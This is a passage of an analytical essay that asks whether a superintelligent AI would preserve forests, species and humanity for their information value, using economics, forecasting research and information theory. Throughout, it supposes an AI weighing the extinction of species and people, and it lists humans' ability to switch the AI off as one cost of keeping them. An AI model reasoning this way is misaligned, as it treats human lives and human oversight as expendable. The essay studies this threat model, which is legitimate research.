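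An AI that considered only clearing the forest now or keeping it for ever would clear it, because keeping it is worth 5 on average. That leaves out the possibility of deciding later. Waiting is worth

$$0.05 \times 100 + 0.95 \times 9 = 13.55.$$

If the AI waited but learned nothing, it would clear the forest and gain 9. The information is therefore worth 4.55, more than the 1 lost through delay. Waiting is better whenever the chance of finding something is above about 1.1 per cent.

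Now give the AI a third choice. For 1 unit it can make a record of the forest before clearing it, and the record captures a share $s$ of whatever the forest would have yielded. Recording and clearing is worth

$$10 - 1 + 0.05 \times 100s = 9 + 5s,$$

which is more than 13.55 once $s$ exceeds 0.91. A record that captures 95 per cent of the forest's useful information is a good enough reason to clear it.

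The 5 per cent chance does not affect that threshold, because both plans end with 9 if the forest contains nothing useful. If it does contain something, waiting gives 100 and recording gives $9 + 100s$, so recording is better when $s$ is above 0.91. The option value comes from keeping the information available, so it is a reason to keep the living forest only if the forest is the best way to do that. Whether records of living things can capture as much as 91 per cent is a separate and difficult question.

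The result changes if the AI has little use for the land. Suppose clearing the forest is worth only 1 now and 0.9 later. Waiting is then worth 5.86, while making a perfect record and clearing the forest now is worth only 5, because making the record uses up everything the AI gains from the land. Low demand for the Earth's materials therefore protects the forest more than a high value placed on its contents does, as in Musk's remark about the minuscule gain in robots.

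A superintelligence could also finish its survey much sooner than a human research programme could. It would lose less by waiting, so it would be more willing to wait, but the wait would also end sooner. If the AI needs a week to find out whether the forest is useful, the argument gives it a reason to spare the forest for a week. Any reason to spare it for longer would have to come from questions the AI has not thought of yet, and the AI would give those less weight as it became more confident that it had thought of everything important.

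### One more species for a drug company

Bioprospecting, the search for useful substances in wild organisms, offers a way to estimate what information from ecosystems is worth. In the 1990s, conservationists hoped that drug companies would pay to protect rainforests for the medicines they might contain, and economists tried to calculate how much a company should pay.

*Valuing Biodiversity for Use in Pharmaceutical Research* (Simpson, Sedjo and Reid, 1996) calculates an upper limit on the value of one more species. In its model, a company looking for a particular drug tests species one at a time. Each test costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$. A success pays $R$ and ends the search, because a second species containing the same compound adds nothing. For example, tea and coffee both contain caffeine, as Resources for the Future's *Biodiversity Prospecting* points out.

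If the company already has $n$ species to test, one more helps only when all the others fail. Its value for one search is therefore

$$(pR - c)(1 - p)^n.$$

*Search, bioprospecting, and biodiversity conservation* (Costello and Ward, 2007) lists the numbers that Simpson and colleagues used. A success pays \$450 million, a test costs \$3,600, there are 250,000 plant species, and the chance $p$ that a test succeeds is 0.000012, or about 1 in 83,000. The expected gain from testing the extra species is \$5,400 minus \$3,600, or \$1,800. That test is needed only if every other species fails, which has a chance of about 5 per cent, so the extra species is worth about \$90 for one search.

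In the model, 10.52 searches take place every year, forever. At a 10 per cent discount rate, they are together worth about 105 times as much as a single search, so the species is worth about \$9,400.

That figure depends very much on $p$. The next table changes $p$ and leaves everything else as it was.

| Chance of success per test | Gain from testing the extra species | Chance that all the others fail | Value over all searches |
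|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000008 | \$0 | 14% | \$0 |
| 0.000012 | \$1,800 | 5% | \$9,400 |
| 0.00003 | \$9,900 | 0.06% | \$580 |
| 0.00012 | \$50,400 | 1 in 11 trillion | less than a millionth of a dollar |

Testing doesn't pay when success is very unlikely, and if success is ten times as likely as Simpson and colleagues assumed, somebody will almost certainly find the drug in another plant first. The value peaks when $p$ is close to $1/n + c/R$, which is exactly 0.000012 with these numbers. Costello and Ward note that Simpson and colleagues chose $p$ to maximize the value, so \$9,400 is a generous estimate. Spread over land, it comes to at most \$21 a hectare, in western Ecuador, which had more unique plant species per hectare than any other region in the study.

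Plants as a group are still valuable to drug research. With the same numbers, access to all 250,000 species is worth about \$15 billion, or an average of \$60,000 each. But if half of them disappeared, the total would fall by only 18 per cent, because the other half would probably contain what the company was looking for.

An AI that valued species only for searches like these could therefore want to keep many of them but not all. If it had to give up \$50,000 worth of other things to spare each species, it would do best to keep about 111,000 and let the other 139,000 go extinct. Information becomes a strong reason for conservation after most of the loss has happened. Costello and Ward found the same effect in their estimates for land. Under their range of assumptions, the average value of the richest region is \$1.23 a hectare. It rises to \$60 if only the 150,371 species unique to the world's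 most diverse regions survive, and to \$700 if only 62,500 species are left.

Drug companies have behaved much as the model predicts. In the best-known agreement, Merck invested less than \$5 million in Costa Rica's National Biodiversity Institute. According to Costello and Ward, the first commercial products from Costa Rica's wildlife came only in 2005, from another company. They were an enzyme for processing cotton and a fluorescent protein.

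### Sources that look promising in advance

The model treats every species as equally likely to contain a drug, but biologists can predict which ones are more promising. Rausser and Small (2000), in *Valuing Research Leads*, point out that nobody searches a large collection in random order. Many plants defend themselves with chemicals because they can't run away, especially in places such as rainforests where insects are numerous. Frogs have no shell, and many are poisonous. Researchers found one anticoagulant after screening venom from only seventy species of snake. The US National Park Service was issuing about 25 permits a year to collect samples from the hot springs at Yellowstone, presumably because researchers thought the springs more promising than other places.

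A promising source is valuable because testing it first may save the company from testing many worse ones. Rausser and Small (1999), in *Bioprospecting with prior ecological information*, give a formula for this saving when ordinary sources are in unlimited supply and worth testing. For a single promising source with a chance $p_1$ of success, among ordinary sources with a chance $p$, the value is

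$$c\left(\frac{p_1}{p} - 1\right).$$

If ordinary species succeed once in 10,000 tests and each test costs \$3,600, a search costs \$36 million on average. Testing a plant with a 1 per cent chance of success would save 1 per cent of that on average, or \$360,000. After subtracting the cost of the test, the plant is worth about \$356,000 for one search. An ordinary species is worth nothing in the same search, because the average saving from testing it only equals the cost of the test.

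The prize $R$ doesn't appear in this formula. A company would pay the same for the promising plant whether the drug was worth a billion dollars or a trillion, because it expects to find the drug eventually.

Rausser and Small estimated that the best land could be worth about \$9,000 a hectare, more than four hundred times the earlier figure. To find out where the difference came from, Costello and Ward kept Rausser and Small's numbers and changed only the order of the search. They found that knowing where to look made very little difference. In western Ecuador the value was \$9,177 a hectare when the company tested the best sites first, \$8,836 when it tested them in random order and \$8,455 when it tested the worst first.

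Most of the gap came from other assumptions. Rausser and Small counted only the 39,605 species in the regions they studied, which raised the value by a factor of 12.5. They also assumed that the number of species grows in proportion to land area, when it grows much more slowly, which raised the value by another factor of 4. More searches and cheaper tests accounted for most of the rest.

Costello and Ward then varied the chances of species in their own model, making the best over fifty times as promising as the worst. The average value of the most promising land rose from \$1.23 to \$14 a hectare. Prior knowledge can therefore multiply the land's value, but \$14 a hectare still wouldn't persuade many landowners to keep a forest.

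### A much better searcher

A superintelligence would differ from a drug company in several ways, some of which would make an extra species more valuable. The table starts from the \$9,400 case and makes one change at a time.

| Change | Value of one more ordinary species |
|---|---|
| None | \$9,400 |
| Testing is free | \$28,000 |
| Discount rate is 1% instead of 10% | \$94,000 |
| Prize is 100 times larger | \$2.8 million |
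| AI adds 250,000 equally promising designs of its own | \$470 |
| Each test is ten times likelier to succeed | less than a millionth of a dollar |

A discovery could realistically be worth more to an AI than to a company. A company counts only its own profit, and Simpson and Craft (1996) note in *The Social Value of Using Biodiversity in New Pharmaceutical Product Research* that most earlier estimates left out the full benefit to society. An AI that controlled the economy would gain everything a discovery was worth to it. It might also care much more about the distant future than a company does.

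But a better searcher would probably also succeed more often. It could find uses for compounds that a human chemist would discard, so more species would contain something usable and each would be easier to replace. This effect far outweighs the others. If a success is worth 100 times as much but is also ten times as likely, one more species is still worth less than a cent.

Faster testing has a limited benefit. Simpson and Sedjo (1996), in *Investments in Biodiversity Prospecting and Incentives for Conservation*, examined investment in faster testing, which lets a company reach the last species sooner and so discount any profit from it less. The fastest possible search would test every species at once, and the formula that gave \$9,400 already assumes no delay within a search.

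Cheaper testing reduces the value of promising sources. In the earlier example, the plant with a 1 per cent chance of success was worth \$356,000 when a test cost \$3,600. If the same test cost an AI \$3.60, the plant would be worth only \$356, because the AI could cheaply test the ordinary species instead. Better prediction raises the value of a plant that the AI recognises as promising, but once the AI can predict exactly which molecule the plant contains, it no longer needs the plant to find out.

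A superintelligence might already have solved the easy problems and be left with ones whose answers are very rare. Even then, one more source among $n$ equally promising ones adds at most about $0.37/n$ of the prize for any one question, whatever the chance of success and even if testing is free. This follows from the formula because $p(1-p)^n$ is largest when $p$ is about $1/n$.

The same limit applies to people, if an AI regards them as equally promising and independent sources of an answer. With eight billion people and a prize worth \$100 trillion, the last person adds at most about \$4,600. Over thousands of such questions, those amounts might add up to enough to make each person well worth keeping. But the last person adds that much on a question only if about one person in eight billion has the answer. If one person in a hundred million has it, the chance that nobody else does is about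 $10^{-35}$.

Sources don't have to be species or people. If an AI can generate its own candidates, they also count towards $n$ and make living sources easier to replace, as the \$470 row shows. Rausser and Small gave a reason to expect less of this replacement in chemistry. When chemists generate huge numbers of candidate drugs by machine, they usually start from a compound that already shows some effect, because there are too many possible molecules to search blindly. Natural compounds are often good starting points, although that may be truer for human chemists than for an AI that understands chemistry much better.

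### Distinct sources and duplicates

All these formulas count sources, but two sources can be nearly the same. The economist Martin Weitzman worked out in the 1990s how to value a collection whose members overlap. In a 1998 paper, "The Noah's Ark Problem", he compared species to libraries and their genes to books. The diversity of a collection of libraries is the number of different books in it, so losing a library reduces diversity only by the number of its books that no other library has.

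Suppose each of a hundred beetle species has 1,000 books, 990 that all the species share and 10 that no other species has. Together they hold 1,990 different books. Two unrelated species with 1,000 books each hold 2,000. An AI interested only in the books would rather keep the two unrelated species than all hundred beetles.

The value of each library also depends on what else survives. Losing one of the hundred beetles means losing 10 books if the others survive, but all 1,000 if it is the only one left. An AI that cleared habitats one at a time would need to recalculate the value of the remaining species after each clearing. Otherwise it could destroy the whole group while counting only 10 books for each species.

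Weitzman also factored cost into his ranking of species. He added a species' distinctness to its direct usefulness, multiplied the sum by how much protection improves its chance of survival, and divided by the cost of that protection. If protection helps two species equally and neither has any direct use, one with 1,000 unique books that costs 50 to protect scores 20. The other, a beetle with 10 unique books that costs 0.1 to protect, scores 100 and ranks first.

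By this measure, humanity as a whole looks very distinct. No other species on Earth has written a book or built a telescope, so if an AI lost all people and all its records of them, no other species could replace what was lost. But protecting people would take a lot of land and energy, and they might try to switch the AI off. People are also much more alike than different, both in their genes and in most of what they know.

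How much the information people supply overlaps depends partly on the observer. A superintelligence could notice differences between two people that no human researcher would, which would reduce the overlap, but it could also work out more about one person from what it knew of the others. For example, an AI that was very good at inferring languages from related ones might gain little from one more dialect of Italian, but still have a good reason to keep the last speakers of a language with no known relatives, at least until it had learned the language from them.

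## What human ideas and judgement would add

People could also improve answers an AI already has. Someone who is worse at a task than a superintelligence can still improve the result if they make different mistakes. The size of the improvement depends on how much worse they are and how different their mistakes are.

### When a worse forecast improves a better one

In 1969 the economists J. M. Bates and Clive Granger worked out how best to combine two forecasts of the same quantity. As *Forecast combinations* (2022) explains, they assumed that both forecasts are unbiased (neither too high nor too low on average) and that the typical size of each one's errors stays the same over time. They then chose the weights that minimize the combined forecast's error variance (its average squared error).

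Let $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_H$ be the typical sizes of the AI's and the human's errors, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between those errors. If the human's forecast gets weight $w$ and the AI's gets $1-w$, the error variance is

$$w^2\sigma_H^2 + (1-w)^2\sigma_A^2 + 2w(1-w)\,\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_H.$$

The weight that minimises this is

$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_A^2 - \rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_H}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_H^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_H}.$$

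The bottom of the fraction is the variance of the gap between the two forecasts, so it is always positive. The human therefore gets a positive weight only if

$$\rho < \frac{\sigma_A}{\sigma_H}.$$

Suppose the human's errors are five times as large as the AI's.

| Correlation between errors | Best weight on the human | Fall in error variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| 0.1 | 2% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
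| 0.5 | −7% | 11% |
| 0.8 | −17% | 50% |

The human adds a little when the errors are unrelated and nothing when they correlate at 0.2. The correlation is exactly 0.2 if the AI knows everything the human knows and makes the best possible use of it, because the human's error is then the AI's error plus some unrelated mistakes. A person's forecast therefore gets a positive weight only if it contains something that the AI has missed.

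When the correlation is above 0.2, the human tends to make the AI's mistakes on a larger scale, so the AI can improve its forecast by moving away from the human's. At a correlation of 0.5, if the AI predicts 100 and the human predicts 114, the best combined forecast is 99. The large gains at the bottom of the table come from this correction. But an AI that found such a pattern could look for the flaw in its own reasoning and fix it, and would then no longer need the human's mistakes.

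The AI would also have to estimate the weight from past errors. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) gives a formula for the accuracy lost by estimating it. When the errors are uncorrelated, an AI with about 25 past questions to learn from would lose as much accuracy as it gained from the human. With thousands of past questions, it would lose almost none.

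A crowd can do much better than one person. If 25 people each make errors five times as large as the AI's, and all the errors are independent, the average of their estimates is as accurate as the AI's estimate. Combining that average with the AI's estimate halves the error variance. But people tend to make the same mistakes. If any two people's errors correlate at 0.3, even the average of eight billion people's estimates has errors about 2.7 times as large as the AI's, and combining it with the AI's estimate cuts the error variance by at most 12 per cent.

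Averaging people's judgements also leaves the threshold unchanged, because it doesn't remove the mistakes they share with the AI. If each person's errors correlate at 0.2 with the AI's, even the average of everyone's judgements gets a weight of zero. An AI trained on human writing might well share our mistakes to that extent.

### The theorem that diversity beats ability

Averaging works better for forecasts than for ideas. An AI that can recognise a good idea can keep it and discard the rest, so a person who is usually wrong might still be worth listening to. In 2004 Lu Hong and Scott Page published a theorem that seems to support this, in which a random group of problem solvers outperforms a group of the best individual ones.

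In their model, one solver improves a proposed solution until they get stuck, and then another group member continues from there. All solvers agree on which solutions are better. Every solver sometimes gets stuck before reaching the best solution, but some type of solver can improve any solution that is not the best. The groups come from a very large population that contains many copies of each type.

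Suppose there are ten starting points, and the best type of solver reaches the best solution from nine of them. In a large enough population, the top-ranked solvers are all copies of this type, so a group of them still gets stuck when it starts from the tenth. A large enough random group almost certainly includes somebody who can make progress where they get stuck, even if that person does much worse from the other nine.

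In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem has very little content, because the result follows almost immediately once the "best" group consists of copies of one solver and the random group contains every type. She also argued that the computer simulations Hong and Page published with the theorem showed the benefits of randomness rather than diversity. Page published a reply, and the philosopher Daniel Singer defended the diversity interpretation of the simulations in 2019. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) rejects Page's reply and argues that copying solvers and choosing them at random have nothing to do with diversity or ability. Using assumptions it presents as fairer, it proves a different theorem in which ability beats diversity.

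Thompson's criticism matters here because the theorem assumes that people can make progress where a superintelligence is stuck, which a defender of humanity would need to prove. The theorem also compares a varied group with a group of copies, but an AI could build other AIs that approach problems differently.

### What became of the human in chess

Chess players have worked with computers for decades, and their share of the work has shrunk as the programs have improved. In 2005 amateurs won an online "freestyle" tournament open to any mixture of people and computers. *AI in Chess* (2026) quotes the former world champion Garry Kasparov's conclusion that a weak player with a machine and a better process had beaten both a strong computer alone and a strong player with a machine and a worse process.

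The same overview dates the era of such teams, which chess players call centaurs, from 1998 to about 2014, and describes machines as dominant since then. It puts the best program about 820 rating points above the best human. With a gap that large, the human would score less than one point in a hundred games on average, but the figure is rough because people and programs mostly play in separate competitions.

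People still contribute in correspondence chess, where players have days to choose a move and may use programs. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* describes research into openings as joint work between the player and the program. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, a player describes preparing new opening moves, including a human-inspired one that he played on move 12 against the reigning Russian correspondence champion. The human's job seems to have moved from choosing moves to choosing which positions the program should study. But a player's account of his own games can't show that the program would have missed the same ideas if it had searched for longer.

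### Experiments with people and AI together

In many other tasks, an AI has done worse with a person's help than alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 100 experiments and found that people and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The combination tended to beat both when the human was the better of the two, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

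Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI, using an almost entirely different set of studies. People working with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experimenters had tested the AI by itself. AI agents did nearly all the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

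The people may still have had something useful to add despite these losses. With the best weights, a combination can never do worse than the AI alone, because it can give the human's judgement a weight of zero. The losses must come from poor ways of combining the two, such as people overruling the AI when they shouldn't. In the earlier example with uncorrelated errors, weighting the human and the AI equally would make the error variance 6.5 times that of the AI alone. A superintelligence would choose the weights itself and could avoid this. Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although they treat this as something to test in future experiments.

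*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) describes a forecasting contest in which language models and people ranked 30 projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter by how much money they would raise, before anyone knew the results. The best model's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the true order, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The best human, one of three people with business-school training, reached 0.45. Combining those two rankings gave 0.67, worse than the model alone. The contest gives enough detail to estimate what a person would have added if the rankings had been weighted better.

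If the combined ranking was roughly an equal average, the two original rankings must have had a correlation of about 0.58. The best weights would then have given the human ranking only a few per cent of the total and left the score at about 0.74. This is a rough estimate because there were only 30 projects, but it is close to what the formula predicts for a much weaker forecaster who knows little that the stronger one doesn't.

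The contest also included 346 people with management experience. Their pooled ranking scored 0.19, barely better than chance. Yet the five projects they ranked highest raised 85 per cent as much as the five most successful projects, compared with 50 per cent for the best individual human's picks. Several models did about as well as the crowd. A crowd that is poor at ranking all the projects may therefore still be good at spotting the few big successes, so a source's usefulness can depend on what the AI uses it for.

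### Forecasters in 2026

During 2026, AI forecasters matched or nearly matched the best human ones. In February, Metaculus (2026), which runs forecasting tournaments, reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reproduces the April leaderboard of ForecastBench, which compares AI with "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records. The superforecasters' median forecast scored 70.9, and the best AI system that could search for information scored 67.9.

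In July the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, announced that several AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. AIs also came second and fifth, and humans third and fourth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

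The superforecasters' predictions on ForecastBench date from 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment that gets less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems kept improving while the human baseline did not change. Good Judgment's business is human forecasting, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute lists the same problem among its own caveats. People may still be better at some kinds of question. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that experts thought AI remained worse than top superforecasters at conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

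Some of the AI systems' accuracy also comes from people. On questions taken from prediction markets, ForecastBench gives every entrant the current market price, which combines the bets of many traders. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, calculated in August that no entrant had convincingly beaten that price, after adjusting for the number of forecasters tested (527). The superforecasters had not beaten it either. However, the Hindustan Times article mentions a company whose AI bets when its forecast differs from the market's, and whose portfolio had grown by 6 per cent since June.

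A human partner should be most useful to an AI when the two are about equally accurate. If their accuracy is equal and their errors correlate at 0.8, averaging their forecasts cuts the error variance by 10 per cent. This supports the case for "Superforecasters plus AI" in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. But the benefit disappears quickly as the AI improves. At the same correlation, the optimal weight on the human's forecast falls to zero once the AI's errors are 20 per cent smaller than the human's.

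Another AI, instead of people, may be able to supply judgements whose mistakes differ from the superintelligence's. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) tested every possible team of five forecasts drawn from five models, with at most three from any one model, on 113 questions. The best team used four of the models. Choosing the best team without Grok 4 lowered the score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where perfect foresight scores 100. Excluding GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro instead lowered it by less than 0.1. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model alone, but its forecasts were less like the others'.

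Aitchison and colleagues explain this with an identity from 1994, which holds exactly for squared errors when every forecast has equal weight:

$$\text{group's error} = \text{average member's error} - \text{disagreement}.$$

Disagreement here is the average squared distance between each forecast and the group's forecast. The identity guarantees that a group does at least as well as its average member, but it may do worse than its best member. In the earlier example with the weak human, the average squared error is 13 and the disagreement is 6.5, so the pair's squared error is 6.5, while the AI's alone is 1. Disagreement helps only if the partner is accurate enough, and as AI improves, other AIs are more likely than people to remain so.

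### Human research ideas

Research might be a better test of human originality than forecasting. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents try to reduce faults in language models, such as deception and flattery. They also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults for which the researchers had proposed ideas, after about six hours of work on average. Computing for the agents cost about \$4 an hour, while the researchers received \$150.

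Chen and colleagues say they do not treat this as a direct comparison. The agents could test a method, see its score and try again, while the humans submitted an idea once and never learned how it did. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, and the best of many noisy scores is usually an overestimate.

A second experiment gives better evidence on whether the human ideas added anything. The researchers started 30 new runs from a human idea and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Both groups did about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either. But all the agents began by reading published research, most of it presumably by people, so the experiment tested the value of one more human idea to an AI that already had access to thousands. It also covered only problems with automatic scoring, where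 an AI can easily find out which of its ideas work.

### Are language models' ideas too alike?

If AI systems all have the same ideas, people could be valuable even when their ideas are worse on average. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, put 100 requests with no single right answer to more than 70 language models and collected 50 responses from each model to each request. They measured similarity on a scale where unrelated responses score between 0.1 and 0.2 and identical ones score 1. In 79 per cent of cases, a model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models produced exactly the same motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

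In a test that asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most responses compared it to a river and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of the responses, but the rest used many different comparisons, including a sculptor, a pickpocket and a glacier.

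They also questioned how much one can infer from the similarity scores. Two responses to the same request share a topic and a style even when the ideas differ. In their tests, 20 to 32 per cent of pairs with different ideas still scored above 0.8. The original pairs did so two to three times as often, so topic and style don't explain all of the similarity. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and Jiang and colleagues had no human responses for comparison.

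Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human responses in a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of what they received. This is a problem for the experiment and also for the hopeful argument, since people who get their ideas from an AI have less to tell it that it doesn't already know.

In 2024 Lennart Meincke and colleagues collected ideas for products to sell to college students, and found that GPT-4's ideas were less varied than those from groups of people. When they asked the model to work through the task in steps, its ideas were almost as varied as the people's.

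### Attempts to restore variety

Changing how a model picks its words has had limited success. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling, which lets a model choose less likely words when it is unsure of the next one. It reduced the most extreme repetition, but 61 per cent of response pairs still scored above 0.8 for similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that this result is weak evidence about other methods, because the human ratings collected by min-p's inventors show no gain in variety.

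Changes to the request, such as asking the model to write as a poet who avoids clichés, were more successful. Among classifiable responses, the share using the most common idea fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent. The effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. The new requests clearly made the wording more varied, but may not have produced many new ideas.

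Selecting for novelty can also move an AI away from its usual approaches. The automated researchers that Chen and colleagues built tended to settle on one approach to each fault, and 98 per cent of their methods for flattery used the same basic technique. When the team accepted only methods that another AI judged to be novel, the winning methods' novelty scores rose from 39 to 64 on flattery and from 42 to 66 on power-seeking. The human ideas scored 36 and 41. In a separate test of behaviour, the more novel method did much better on power-seeking and worse on flattery. A person might judge originality differently from an AI, but by the AI judge's standard the human ideas were no more original than the agents' methods were before novelty was required.

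Much of the uniformity appears to be a by-product of training. In 2023 Robert Kirk and colleagues found that training a model on human preferences made its outputs less varied than training it on examples alone. Jiayi Zhang and colleagues argued in 2025 that this happens partly because human raters tend to prefer familiar-sounding text. They got more varied answers by asking a model to list several possibilities with the probability of each. The same year, Jack Lanchantin and colleagues trained models with rewards for good answers that were also rare, which made the outputs more varied with little loss of quality.

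An AI that needed more variety could use all these methods, or build models that imitate many different people. None of the experiments establishes that a model has as many ideas as humanity does, and it is harder still to know whether an AI could keep adding new ones indefinitely. People can also differ from an AI because they have seen something it has not. If a nurse notices that a new drug makes her patients sleep badly, the AI can't learn this by prompting itself for more original answers, though it could learn it from a sensor beside each bed.

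## How far an AI can find new ideas without outside sources

An AI can't find out by thinking that a drug keeps a nurse's patients awake, and information theory gives the exact reason. Let $X$ be a fact about the world, $Y$ everything the AI has observed, and $Z$ anything it works out from $Y$, using as much computing and as many random guesses as it likes. The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ is how many bits of uncertainty about $X$ disappear, on average, for someone who learns $Y$. The data processing inequality states that

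$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y).$$

To see why, split what $Y$ and $Z$ together reveal about $X$ in two ways:

$$I(X;Y) + I(X;Z \mid Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y \mid Z).$$

The second term on the left is zero, because $Z$ adds no information about $X$ once $Y$ is known. The last term on the right is never negative, so $I(X;Z)$ can't exceed $I(X;Y)$.

Suppose a beetle has one of eight equally likely versions of a gene, and the AI's data on related beetles rule out four of them. Identifying the version takes three bits of information, and the data contain one. The AI can find that one bit by thinking, but for the other two it has to examine the beetle or something that carries a trace of it. This limit on what thinking can find is the strongest mathematical support for the hopeful argument, but it applies only to contingent facts. Real thinkers may also fall far short of the limit, since nobody has worked out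 everything that follows from what they have seen.

### What computation can teach a limited thinker

The inequality doesn't account for the effort of working out what known information implies. The number 8,051 already determines its prime factors, 83 and 97, but only a thinker with unlimited computing power would learn nothing from being told them. Similarly, a proof follows from the axioms and the best move in a chess position follows from the rules, but someone still has to find them.

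Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure of what a thinker with limited computing power can learn. They consider every program $P$ that can predict some data $X$ within a time limit, and pick the one that minimises

$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right].$$

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is how many more bits it takes to specify the data, given the program's predictions. For the best program, the first term is called epiplexity and measures the structure that the observer can learn. The second is called time-bounded entropy and measures whatever still looks random. The idea is close to Schmidhuber's compression progress, with a limit on computing time added.

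Computation can produce a lot of apparent randomness with almost no structure. A cryptographic random number generator might stretch a 256-bit seed into a million bits. An observer with unlimited time could try every seed, so the output contains at most 256 bits of information. But Finzi and colleagues prove that such output looks almost completely random to an observer with a realistic time limit, and offers almost nothing to learn.

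Other computations do produce structure. Finzi and colleagues used cellular automata, rows of cells that are each on or off. A fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its present state and those of its two neighbours. The researchers started with random rows of 64 cells, applied one of three equally short rules 48 times, and trained language models to predict the result. With rule 15, which produces a repeating pattern, the models soon predicted perfectly. With rule 30, they made no progress. With rule 54, they kept improving with more computing power and learned far more structure than with either of the other rules.

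An AI could generate things to learn by running tiny programs, and more computing power would usually give it more to learn. If it wanted only structure, it could study cellular automata instead of people. Finzi and colleagues warn that epiplexity, their measure of structure, does not measure whether that structure is useful for any particular task, so an AI with other goals would have to be more selective about what it studied.

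### Learning from self-made tasks

An AI can turn computation into skill by proposing a task, attempting it many times, checking which attempts succeeded and training on those. Suppose a model solves a type of problem once in ten attempts. In twenty attempts it has an 88 per cent chance of at least one success, and a reliable checker will identify any that succeed. After training on many such successes, the model may solve these problems on the first try.

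The verifier, which checks the model's attempts, provides information the model could not work out for itself. Each pass or fail gives at most one bit, falling to about 0.47 bits when one attempt in ten succeeds and to zero when the model always succeeds or always fails. The AI therefore has to keep proposing tasks that it sometimes solves and sometimes fails.

AlphaGo Zero, which Google DeepMind published in 2017, learned the board game Go from the rules alone, starting with random moves and never seeing a human game. In each position it searched through possible continuations to find a better move than its neural network would have picked alone. It then trained the network to choose such moves and to predict the winner. The rules served as the verifier because they determine who has won. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo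 that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. It had rediscovered corner sequences that human players had developed over centuries, and it came to prefer some that they didn't use. It also played better than a similar network that DeepMind trained on expert human games, although it was worse at predicting the experts' moves.

*Absolute Zero* (2025) extended the method to general reasoning. A language model writes short programs and sets itself puzzles about them, such as predicting a program's output, finding an input that produces a given output, or reconstructing the program from examples. A computer runs the programs to check the answers and reject programs that crash or behave inconsistently. The model gets no reward for proposing a puzzle that it always or never solves. It got better at both mathematics and programming, although this training included no problems written by people. But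 the model had already learned from a huge amount of human text during pretraining.

Later systems tried to learn without running a program to check answers. In R-Zero, which Chengsong Huang and colleagues built in 2025, one copy of a model sets mathematics questions and another answers each one several times. R-Zero treats the most common answer as correct. As the questions got harder, the share of these answers that were actually correct fell from 79 to 63 per cent over three rounds. Bo Liu and colleagues at Meta argued the same year that self-play stalls when the setter and the solver know the same things, and that their mistakes build up. In their system, SPICE, the setter reads documents that the solver can't see, which improved the results. Both systems started with models that had learned from human text.

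A weak verifier fails on hard problems because correct answers to them are rare. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and 5 per cent of wrong ones. If half the model's answers are correct, 95 per cent of the accepted answers will be correct. If only one answer in a hundred is correct, the share of accepted answers that are correct falls to 17 per cent, and the model would be training mostly on mistakes. To bring that share back to 95 per cent, the verifier could accept only about one in 1,900 wrong answers.

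### Training without a check

Without a verifier, training on self-made data can make a model worse. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement data set, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. The models became less accurate and less varied. The ninth continued the start of a passage about medieval church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. The decline was much smaller when the researchers kept a tenth of the original articles in every round.

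When models are trained on the output of earlier models, they lose rare information first, an effect called model collapse. If a word appears once in every thousand words of a text on average, a random sample of a thousand words has a 37 per cent chance of missing it. A model that learned its vocabulary from a sample without the word would never use it, and neither would any model trained on that model's output. An AI that relied on its own writing would soon lose the vocabulary of a language with forty speakers, for example.

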